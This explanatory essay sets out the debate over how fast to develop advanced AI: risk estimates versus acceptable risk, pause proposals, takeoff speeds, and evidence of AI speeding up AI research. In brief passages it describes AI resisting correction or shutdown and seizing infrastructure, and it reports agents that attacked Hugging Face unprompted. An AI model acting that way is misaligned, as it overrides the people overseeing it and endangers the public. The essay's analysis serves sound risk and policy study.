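# Fast or slow: how much extinction risk from advanced AI should society accept?

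## The three quantities in dispute

Advanced AI may bring large gains in wealth and health, but some of the people who build it think it could also kill everyone. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how fast to develop it and how much extinction risk those gains could justify. Much of the disagreement is hard to follow because people treat three different numbers as one.

In September 2026 the argument reached the general public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. A day later Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He also wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for keeping the most powerful future systems safe, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic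 researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Hubinger said this was his own view and later added that today's models carry little risk, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. Anthropic continued to develop AI.

The feared course of events is short to state. Developers build systems more capable than people, those systems pursue goals that nobody intended, and people find that they can no longer correct them or switch them off. Such a system could then disrupt water and power supplies or take over missile launchers, to give two of the examples in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*

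The systems in question are called superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including chemistry, law, programming and negotiation. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. AI that roughly matches the best humans is called artificial general intelligence (AGI). The boundary of superintelligence may matter less than the definition suggests. CBS News quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, making the point that a system could become very dangerous by surpassing people at enough things rather than at everything.

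### Which catastrophe

Extinction means the death of every human being. Existential catastrophe is a wider term that covers extinction and any permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a world in which people live on under AI systems they can never again overrule. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out at some point, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe is dying out early.

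A person's p(doom) is the probability they give for AI causing an existential catastrophe. People often state it without defining the catastrophe or giving a date, so one person's "10 percent" may refer to everyone dying by 2036 and another's to humanity being sidelined at some point in the next few centuries. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls that the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock proposed fixing vague predictions of every kind by tying them to an objective measure and a deadline, both of which Hubinger's figure has.

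Estimates of AI risk can depend heavily on how the question is worded. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was working on safety at OpenAI when readers asked him for his estimate. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he gave about a 2 percent chance that the current AI race would play a central causal role in human extinction. He gave a much higher chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause in the coming century, and he expected AI to have some part in any such event because it will have some part in everything.

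### The risk there is and the risk worth taking

The probability of catastrophe, *p*, is a claim about the world and is not enough on its own to decide whether to build the AI. That decision also requires the break-even probability, *p\**, at which building the AI is exactly as good as not building it.

The usual way to find *p\** is through expected value, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up. A 90 percent chance of $100 and a 10 percent chance of nothing have an expected value of $90. Now let *W* be the value of the world without the AI and *A* the value of the world if the AI goes well, and count catastrophe as zero. Building has an expected value of (1 − *p*) × *A*. Setting that equal to *W* gives

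*p\** = 1 − *W*/*A*

*p\** is 50 percent if success would make the world twice as good, and 20 percent if it would make the world a quarter better. This assumes a value of zero for failure, which is contestable. A future of endless suffering would rank below zero and lower *p\**, while a comfortable life without power would rank above zero and raise it.

Two popular comparisons show how much *p\** matters. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* presents a hypothetical in which Boeing's head of safety announces before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-10 chance of ending in catastrophe, which nobody would tolerate. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) thinks humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease, who can expect to die within months if untreated and who may die on the operating table. Such a patient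 might well take a one-in-10 risk and be grateful for it. The danger is the same in both comparisons, but *W* differs because the airline passenger has a good life to go home to and the patient does not.

Bostrom's simplest calculation is an extreme version of the patient's side. He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and would have about 1,400 if it succeeded and lowered everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Then *p\** = 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. This is the value at which expected years of life break even, not an estimate of *p*, and a person who also cares about other things will arrive at a different *p\**.

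Readers confuse the two numbers even when a writer keeps them apart. Before the post on his lack of terror, Aaronson had written that his "Faust parameter", the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, might be as high as 0.02. That is a *p\**. Some readers took it for a *p* and asked why he thought the danger so small. (That his actual estimate for the AI race then also came out at about 2 percent cannot have helped.)

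A small invented case shows what follows from keeping them separate. Three people must each vote on launching a superintelligence, now or never.

| | *p* | *p\** | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 5% | Against |
| Ben | 10% | 30% | For |
| Carla | 1% | 0.5% | Against |

Ana and Ben have the same estimate of the danger but vote on opposite sides. Better evidence about AI systems would not reconcile them, because they disagree about how good the world would be if things went well and how much it is right to risk for that. Ana's and Carla's estimates of the danger differ by a factor of ten, yet they vote the same way, so they could debate whose *p* is correct for years without affecting the decision.

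*W* is more complicated for a single company, because the alternative to building may not be a world without the AI. This bears on why Anthropic builds. Coxon, as quoted by CBS News, says people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, and so feel they must do it themselves. Suppose such a company thinks that its rivals will build superintelligence anyway with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, and that it could get there first with a 10 percent chance. It will go ahead even if its staff would prefer that the whole world stop at any risk above 5 percent. An outsider may doubt the two beliefs this reasoning depends on: that the rivals would go on regardless, and that the company's system would replace theirs instead of adding another competitor and more danger.

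### Risks taken once and risks that add up

The heart patient faces two kinds of risk. The operation is dangerous once, while the disease is a little dangerous every day it goes untreated. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, calls the danger of moving from one condition to another transition risk, and the danger of remaining in one state risk. Launching a superintelligence is a transition risk, and living with nuclear weapons is a state risk. Bostrom concedes that superintelligence may arrive gradually, with no launch day, but treating its arrival as a single event makes the comparison easier to follow.

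To compare the two kinds one has to convert between them. If the risk in each year is *r*, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the total risk is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

and, going the other way, *r* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*). A 10 percent risk over ten years therefore corresponds to 1 − 0.9^(1/10), about 1.05 percent a year. The answer is a little more than 1 percent because each later year's risk applies only in the cases where people are still there to face it. The same effect makes long exposures come out lower than simple addition suggests. In an example from the economist Charles Jones, society runs a risky AI at a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction for 40 years, and the total is about one in three where addition would give 40 percent. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses the continuous version of the formula, 1 − e^(−δ*T*), with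 δ for the yearly risk and *T* for the number of years. At these magnitudes the two versions hardly differ.

Two situations with the same 10 percent risk over ten years can call for quite different conduct. If the risk is spread evenly, stopping after five years avoids only about half of it, and anyone who continues past the tenth year faces another 10 percent in the next decade. After a century at that rate, the total is 65 percent. If all of the risk instead falls on one day in the eighth year, when somebody deploys a superintelligence, stopping after five years avoids all of it, and anyone who survives that day faces no further risk. Hubinger's remark that current models carry little risk suggests he has something closer to the second case in mind, with most of the danger coming from systems that nobody has built yet.

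### What waiting buys and what it costs

Ana, Ben and Carla had to choose between launching now and never launching. Usually it is also possible to launch later, so a third number matters, the value of delay, which is how much the probability of catastrophe falls for each year of postponement. If a year of safety research would cut *p* from 10 percent to 7, Ben may do better to wait, even though he would rather launch today than never. His friend Dev has the same *p* and *p\** but thinks another year would teach researchers nothing, so he launches at once. Delay also matters to opponents of launching. Ana has a reason to hold out until *p* drops to 5 percent, but she has a reason to want a permanent ban only if she thinks it never will.

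The background hazard is the yearly risk that people or humanity face while advanced AI is not deployed, and it counts against delay. Binder's model weighs this hazard against the value of delay, and counts only whether humanity survives both until the launch and through it. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as the yearly proportional rise in the chance of a successful launch exceeds the yearly background risk of extinction.

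Binder illustrates this with a launch risk that shrinks by a tenth each year and a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year. If the launch risk is 10 percent, waiting a year lowers it to 9 percent and raises the chance of success from 90 to 91 percent. This proportional gain of about 1.1 percent outweighs the 0.1 percent background risk, so humanity should wait. Once the launch risk is down to about 1 percent, waiting another year lowers it by only a tenth of a percentage point. The background risk cancels that gain, so humanity should launch.

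The result depends on both inputs, which are assumptions. By the same formula, a government that saw a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction, for instance in a nuclear war, would launch advanced AI at a risk of about 9 percent. Binder reasonably finds this worrying, because an actor that thinks mainly of its own survival will rationally gamble well before the best moment for humanity, even if it is no more optimistic about the technology.

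### Whose lives count, and how soon

Both *p\** and the cost of waiting depend on what one counts as a gain, including how much weight one gives to later benefits. A discount rate is the yearly rate at which future benefits get less weight than present ones. At 3 percent, a benefit a hundred years away counts for about a twentieth of the same benefit today. Most of the 1,400 years in Bostrom's example lie far off, while death in a failed launch would come soon, so discounting here lowers *p\** and favors a later launch. Bostrom notes that the effect can reverse if life after a successful launch would be far better than life now, because an impatient person also dislikes waiting for the improvement.

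The other part is whose lives count. The person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. The impersonal view also counts the good lives of possible future people. If a couple decides not to have a child, nobody has lost anything on the person-affecting view, but the world is missing a good life on the impersonal view. If humanity went extinct, the person-affecting view would count about eight billion deaths, and the impersonal view would add the lost lives of everyone who would have lived afterwards.

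These views differ on how much a year's delay must reduce the risk to be worthwhile. Bostrom uses a figure of about 170,000 deaths a day, or some 62 million a year. Suppose that a successful launch would prevent all of those deaths from the first day, an assumption that favors launching early, and that every death counts equally. Starting from a launch risk of 10 percent, a person-affecting planner should wait another year only if doing so lowers the risk by at least 0.7 percentage points. A planner who cares only about whether humanity survives, and who accepts Binder's background hazard of 0.1 percent, should wait for a reduction of as little as 0.09 percentage points.

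## What "fast" and "slow" mean, and whether slower is safer

"Fast" and "slow" have at least three meanings, which makes it hard to discuss whether a slowdown would lower the risk enough to be worth the wait. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from about human level to far beyond it. A timeline is the date by which somebody expects a given level of AI. Acceleration is a policy meant to bring that date forward, such as repealing rules or subsidizing data centers. Someone can expect a fast takeoff many decades from now and oppose acceleration for that reason.

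### Takeoff speed and timelines

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which gives governments time to argue, legislate and correct their mistakes. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, so people might lose control before most of them noticed anything. He expected a takeoff, if one came, would probably be explosive.

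Using these classes requires deciding when AI reached human level, which is hard if it is far better than people at programming but worse at plumbing. In 2018, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a test that needs only economic statistics. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. World output now grows by roughly 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling it in four years would require growth of 19 percent a year. Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore be the fastest economic change in history, though it would probably count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

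A slow takeoff can still come early. Suppose two worlds both get superintelligence in 2035. In the slow-takeoff world, output doubles between 2030 and the end of 2033 and doubles again in 2034. In the fast-takeoff world, growth stays near 3 percent until 2034, and then the economy transforms abruptly. In 2032, there would be far more upheaval in the slow-takeoff world. Much of Christiano's point was that in a slow takeoff, weaker systems transform the economy before the strongest ones arrive, so the big changes start sooner.

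In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, combined the two scales in an essay called *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Timelines can be short or long and takeoff can be fast or slow, and he thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest of the four combinations. He expected shorter timelines to make coordination easier and to leave less idle computing power that could speed up a takeoff. A slow takeoff would give researchers time to learn from real systems and everyone else time to adapt.

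The argument's weakness is that an early start makes takeoff slower only if computing power is scarce when AI reaches human level. OpenAI has since done a good deal to make computing power plentiful. In January 2025 it announced, with several partners, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers within four years. That month Altman wrote in a public question-and-answer thread that a fast takeoff seemed more plausible to him than it had a couple of years earlier.

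By September 2026, Altman was agreeing with a call to slow down from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman as saying, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," which means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. His position has changed less than it may seem, since he had already written in 2023 that leading developers might one day need to agree to limit the growth of computing power for new models. OpenAI also still hopes that by March 2028 it will have an AI system that can advance AI research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Such a system is the development most likely to make a takeoff fast.

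### Signs that AI is speeding up AI research

Much of the case for a fast takeoff rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps people build better AI, which then helps them more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has taken the closest outside look at this process. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

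The team measured progress on an index that combines many benchmarks. The Indian Express reports that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to help from AI.

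The figure is less certain than the interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and that the speed-up falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

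Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure, estimating in informal polls that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

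Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, including that it saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

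Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive projection puts full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human help, less than a year away. He notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that, within about a year, its models went from doing tasks that take people an hour and a half to doing tasks that take 12 hours. It projects that they could do tasks that take several weeks in 2027.

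Against such projections, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has argued that the outside world limits how fast AI can progress. Engineers can't fix a self-driving car's failures until they occur on real roads, and the public may not agree to be test subjects. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan debate how far this argument holds. It seems strongest for products that people must use or trust, and weakest for AI research, where an experiment can fail inside a data center without hurting anybody. AI could therefore advance quickly in the laboratory while the economy changes slowly, and Christiano's test would not detect this until late.

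METR's findings concern the approach to human-level AI rather than a takeoff, since people still direct the work at Anthropic and use the models mainly as assistants. But the findings make a decades-long takeoff less plausible, unless a bottleneck appears that METR could not see.

### The argument for going slower

The argument that slower is safer needs four premises:

1. Extra time makes AI safer.
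2. Rivals do not fill the gap.
3. Unused hardware and better algorithms do not pile up and cause a sudden jump later.
4. People can enforce a slowdown and end it without doing worse harm.

The more extra time teaches researchers, the more leakage to rivals and misgovernment the argument can survive.

### Whether extra time makes AI safer

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks slowing down makes more sense now than it did in 2023. He saw little sense in the first calls for a pause that year because the models could not act coherently in the world or seriously deceive anyone. He compared studying them to learn about dangerous AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. In July 2026, for example, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei believes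 that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers spend the time on alignment. Bostrom likewise expects the most useful months to come after a capable system exists and before its full deployment.

Others agree that time helps but think Amodei wants far too little of it. Eli Lifland works on forecasts at the AI Futures Project, a research group. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) says he does not believe that researchers, even with AI helping them, are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years. Relatedly, Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts developers can build AI safely but does not explain why he believes it.

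Waiting can be worthwhile even if safety research progresses slowly. Suppose ten years of research would lower the risk from 20 percent to 5 percent, an average of 1.5 percentage points a year. That is more than double the 0.7 points a year required by the planner who counts only existing people. So Lifland and Amodei could both be right to want a slowdown and still disagree by a decade about how long it should last. Nobody has measured how much risk a year of research removes, and the amount probably varies from year to year.

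There is one small record of how a company has used extra time. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. The delay let it move staff to security and monitoring, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. This work is useful, especially if thieves or runaway agents would have exploited those issues, but it is ordinary software maintenance and is little evidence of how fast anyone is learning to align a superintelligence.

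Time also helps people outside the laboratories, such as legislators, who might hold only one hearing during a six-month takeoff. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

### Whether rivals fill the gap

If one developer slows down, its competitors may carry on. Bostrom warns that work may move to less scrupulous companies or less cooperative states, and he estimates that whoever is ahead now leads by only a few months.

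A little arithmetic shows when this objection succeeds. Take again a company that could launch at a 10 percent risk and a rival that would launch at 15. A pause would let the leader lower its own risk to 8 percent, but with some probability *q* the rival would overtake it and launch first. Total risk after the pause is

8(1 − *q*) + 15*q* = 8 + 7*q* percent

which is below 10 percent only if *q* is less than about 29 percent. A company with a year's lead can pause for two months and hardly raise *q* at all. A company that is two months ahead and pauses for a year has almost certainly handed the launch to its rival. The objection therefore counts heavily against long pauses by one company or one country, and much less against short pauses or pauses that the rivals share.

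Anthropic provided a weak test in the autumn of 2026, when it put general releases of new frontier models on hold. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plans, counts four frontier models released by Google between mid-October and November 18. Google may have set those dates long before, but the releases went ahead even though Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, had publicly supported Amodei's proposal in September.

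The usual reply is to slow down together. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, though he concedes that parts of this are legally difficult without government support. He would instead restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protect American models from theft, and act against unauthorized distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. These measures are meant to lengthen the American lead so that American companies can use some of that time for safety.

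Lifland thinks that even a protected lead would be far too short for the years of slowdown he considers necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume only if China proved determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Mowshowitz worries less about China than Amodei does. He believes the American lead is larger and doubts that China would push the frontier very far on its own.

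The two ways of handling China conflict. Chip controls may allow time for a unilateral slowdown, but they also make a joint one look like a trick to keep China behind, and Beijing has read it that way. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi Jinping dismissed Amodei's call as a "Cold War playbook" and that the state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to exclude China from the governance of AI. A negotiator who wanted a treaty might have to offer China some chips in exchange, which would leave a smaller lead if the treaty failed.

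### Whether hardware and algorithms pile up

Governments could stop developers from training larger models while chipmakers keep making chips and researchers keep improving algorithms. When the halt ended, developers could use all the new chips and algorithms at once. Altman wanted to avoid this overhang in 2023, and Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause could backfire. Society would also have missed the chance to get used to the intermediate models.

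The jump could be large on paper. The talk *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. Epoch also estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train an equally capable model around threefold a year. If both trends continued during a two-year halt, developers could end it with 144 times (4² × 3²) the effective computing power they started with.

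That figure is almost certainly too high for a real pause. Much of the growth in computing power comes from rising spending, and investors would buy fewer chips if nobody could train on them, though they would still buy some to run existing models. Algorithmic progress also depends on experiments that need large computers.

Governments could instead limit hardware by freezing computing power at today's level. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective computing power would then grow at 44 percent of its former rate on a logarithmic scale. Progress that would have taken five years would take a little over 11, and little idle hardware would build up in the meantime.

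What a slowdown covers can matter more than how long it lasts. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he suspects his model slightly underestimates the effect. Research continued during those weeks, which created a small overhang because most of the progress could be used once training resumed. He also considers a rule that keeps each new frontier model out of capabilities research for its first 14 days. If Anthropic followed it throughout a takeoff, he projects that full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Each 14-day delay is shorter than the pretraining delay, but it interrupts the loop in which each model helps build the next one.

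A broad pause becomes harder to enforce as the technology around it improves. In Bostrom's extreme case, the pause lasts until people can build superintelligence on consumer hardware, and no government could then control who builds it.

### Whether people can enforce a pause and end it

Besides hardware, Bostrom's list includes several political risks. If a pause comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. If campaigners fail to get the pause they demand and no disaster follows, they lose credibility for the next warning. A campaign could push some of its supporters into violence, or provoke AI companies into uniting against it and denying safety researchers money and influence. Governments might respond with bad rules whose paperwork crowds out real safety work.

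Other dangers come from those who don't pause. An exemption for national security would move AI work into the military, where there is less oversight, more interest in destructive uses and perhaps more risk of a coup. Even discussing a pause could alert governments to AI's strategic value. An international agreement would tempt its signatories to cheat, and accusations of cheating could lead to conflict.

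A pause that works would also have drawbacks. It could cause a recession and leave people fighting over a fixed amount of wealth. It would prolong the world's exposure to the dangers of existing AI, and to other threats that better AI might have reduced. The surveillance needed to enforce it could push governments toward totalitarianism.

A delay might also never end. Bostrom compares people deciding when to launch to a swimmer who resolves to enter cold water but keeps putting it off at the edge. Even patient and consistent people could postpone the launch forever if those in charge were always young and healthy enough to gain from waiting a few more decades.

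How much of this applies depends on who does the pausing.

| Kind of pause | What ends it | Bostrom's main worries |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer spends its lead on precautions | A competitor catches up | There may be very little lead to spend |
| One government imposes a moratorium | A political decision | Bureaucracy, a shift to military AI, a halt that lasts too long |
| Governments agree on an international prohibition | A joint decision | Permanent abandonment of advanced AI, or secret work where enforcement is loose |

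The length of Bostrom's list is only weak evidence against a pause. He gives no probabilities, and some of the dangers could not occur together, since a pause too weak to stop secret projects would not also be a global police state. Several would be present without any pause, because an open race also draws in the military and concentrates power. Bostrom says a failed campaign might do some good, for instance by making governments more willing to fund safety research, and he declines to draw a policy from the list. He also sees room for modest cooperation, such as the United States and China suspending large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that the biggest data centers are idle.

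Critics of Amodei's own plans have been hardest on enforcement. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video startup Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. Le Pogam also expects that rules only companies with many lawyers can follow will protect those companies from competition.

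Amodei proposes to address the problem of trust with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have nearly as much access as employees and can check whether a company keeps its promises. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in, but says that neither has given them the full access it promised, because companies have trade secrets to protect. METR's redacted report is consistent with this. If evaluators see the evidence and the public does not, a government would have to rely on the evaluators' word when deciding whether a company had broken a limit, and a rival country would have even less reason to believe them.

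### What people propose

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most demanding proposal in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a worldwide ban that covers advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They suggest requiring international monitoring for anyone whose chips exceed a threshold, which could be as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. They also accept that states may have to destroy a data center that violates the treaty. Their ban has no end date, although Bostrom notes that they seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Covering chips and algorithms lets the ban address the overhang more directly than any rival proposal, but also makes it depend heavily on enforcement.

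In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a narrower statement on superintelligence. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Work on AI short of superintelligence could continue. The scientific condition concerns the probability of catastrophe, and public support bears on whether people accept the remaining risk. The statement has no deadline or enforcement plan, so most of the hard questions about how to end and police a ban are still open.

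In July 2026 a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* gave the more moderate camp its slogan. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, argues that both sides misdescribe their disagreement. The letter's opponents say they want AI to go fast, but the pace they have in mind is modest compared with a takeoff. Most signatories, he says, would be content with AI moving at least that fast, and what they object to is an extreme acceleration. He quotes the AI safety writer Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take it from 65 miles an hour to 10,000.

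Amodei's September essay belongs to this camp. In it, he calls for embedded evaluators, coordination among democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments to the extent that each side can verify what the other does. He went further on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing laws that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and regulate the pace of the frontier. The speed limit would keep a significantly more capable new model out of research on future models for 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend the period. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period for itself as an experiment.

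These measures would provide much less time than the extra year or two he wrote about in September. Lifland projects that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The planner who counts only existing people would accept a five-month delay if it lowered the risk by 0.3 percentage points, which seems easy to achieve if Amodei is right about what researchers can do with the time, but if Lifland is right, most of the danger would remain.

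In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues that AI development should stop rather than slow down. He compares it to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first took Amodei to be suggesting a speed of 50, and now thinks 85 would be closer. He optimistically supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, and Lifland's estimate is lower because people keep working with older models during each wait.

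Amodei rejects stopping as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. This is a good question because such a pause would remove the race with authoritarian states as a reason to continue. If Amodei would still refuse, his case depends on the benefits and his confidence in safety, and export controls matter little to it.

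Bostrom's preferred timing is almost the opposite of Amodei's. He would move quickly to AGI, then be prepared to pause briefly before full deployment, when a month of safety work may be worth the most. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls it accelerationism. That label is fair for the approach to AGI and less so for what comes after, though a company that has raced competitors to AGI may find it hard to slow down before deployment.

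Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to speed up some technologies and slow AI down if necessary. Since 2023 he has argued for defensive acceleration, which means developing technologies that do more to protect people than to help attackers, such as secure software and defenses against pandemics. In January 2025 he added that if milder measures such as legal liability proved insufficient, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. He would prepare for this by building chips that stop working unless international bodies renew their permission every week.

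Accelerationists proper see delay itself as the danger. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen claims that slowing AI will cause preventable deaths, which he likens to murder. He is right that delay could do enormous harm. But whether delay is justified also depends on how much it would reduce the risk, and he does not compare the two.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, sees the danger in central control instead. In a July 2025 letter on what he calls personal superintelligence, he wrote that superintelligence was in sight and that Meta wanted to put it in everyone's hands, unlike companies that would direct it centrally toward automating all valuable work. He acknowledged that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. Wide distribution might protect people against a single company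 or government with too much power, but it makes a later pause harder because no one can recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

President Trump opposes a slowdown because of the AI race. According to Romero, he rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, also disagreed with it. Trump's administration has still adopted some of the smaller steps. Amodei credits it with arranging a hotline to China for reporting AI incidents, and says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encourages evaluation arrangements like Anthropic's. If losing to China is Trump's real objection, a verified agreement that also bound China would address it, and he is one of the two people who could negotiate one.

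## What doomers and optimists disagree about

Journalists and campaigners usually sort the people behind these proposals into "doomers", who want to slow down, and "optimists", who want to press on. "Doomer" is older than the dispute over AI. In the 2000s, people on internet forums about peak oil used it for anyone who expected civilization to collapse when oil ran short, and others later applied it to pessimists about the climate. In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, the journalist Jesse Singal calls Yudkowsky the godfather of the doomer camp and a defector from the optimists.

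"Doomer" is usually an insult, though some people accept it. Liron Shapira, who belongs to the campaign group PauseAI and hosts a show called Doom Debates, uses it for his own side in *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*. Others refuse the label but take the subject very seriously. Dean Ball writes in *2023*, subtitled "Why I am Not a Doomer", that the stakes of AI have grown since that year.

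"Optimist" is a label people like to choose for themselves, as Andreessen did in his manifesto. Their critics prefer "boosters" or "accelerationists". According to Newell Street's *On AI Doom*, Amodei also calls himself an optimist because he puts the chance of a really bad outcome at only 25 percent. Few airline passengers would feel optimistic about a flight with a 25 percent chance of crashing.

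### The case for high risk

Yudkowsky and Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the strongest case for high risk in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has four premises:

1. People can build superhuman AI, and may do so soon.
2. Its goals will not reliably be the ones its developers intended.
3. It could defeat human resistance.
4. If the attempt to control it fails, there will be no second try.

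Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, complaining that people who fear AI start from a couple of assumptions and then add one dubious assumption after another. The probability that every premise is true does fall quickly as premises are added. With four premises, someone who gives each an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, ends up at 41 percent, while someone who gives each 50 percent ends up at 6 percent. Two people who disagree moderately about each premise can therefore disagree widely about the conclusion.

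Yudkowsky has warned about the opposite mistake, making an event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, assumed a 50 percent chance of surviving each, and estimated his overall chance at about 2 percent. The four premises also describe only one route to catastrophe. In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*, Shapira (2026) thinks that even if developers gave superintelligences the right goals, the resulting balance among them would be lethal.

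### Whether superhuman AI is possible and near

In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Alexander had co-written *AI 2027*, a forecast with one ending in which a superintelligent AI exterminates humanity. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he thinks such debates reward zingers over truth, but he stood by his view that most doomer scenarios are preposterous.

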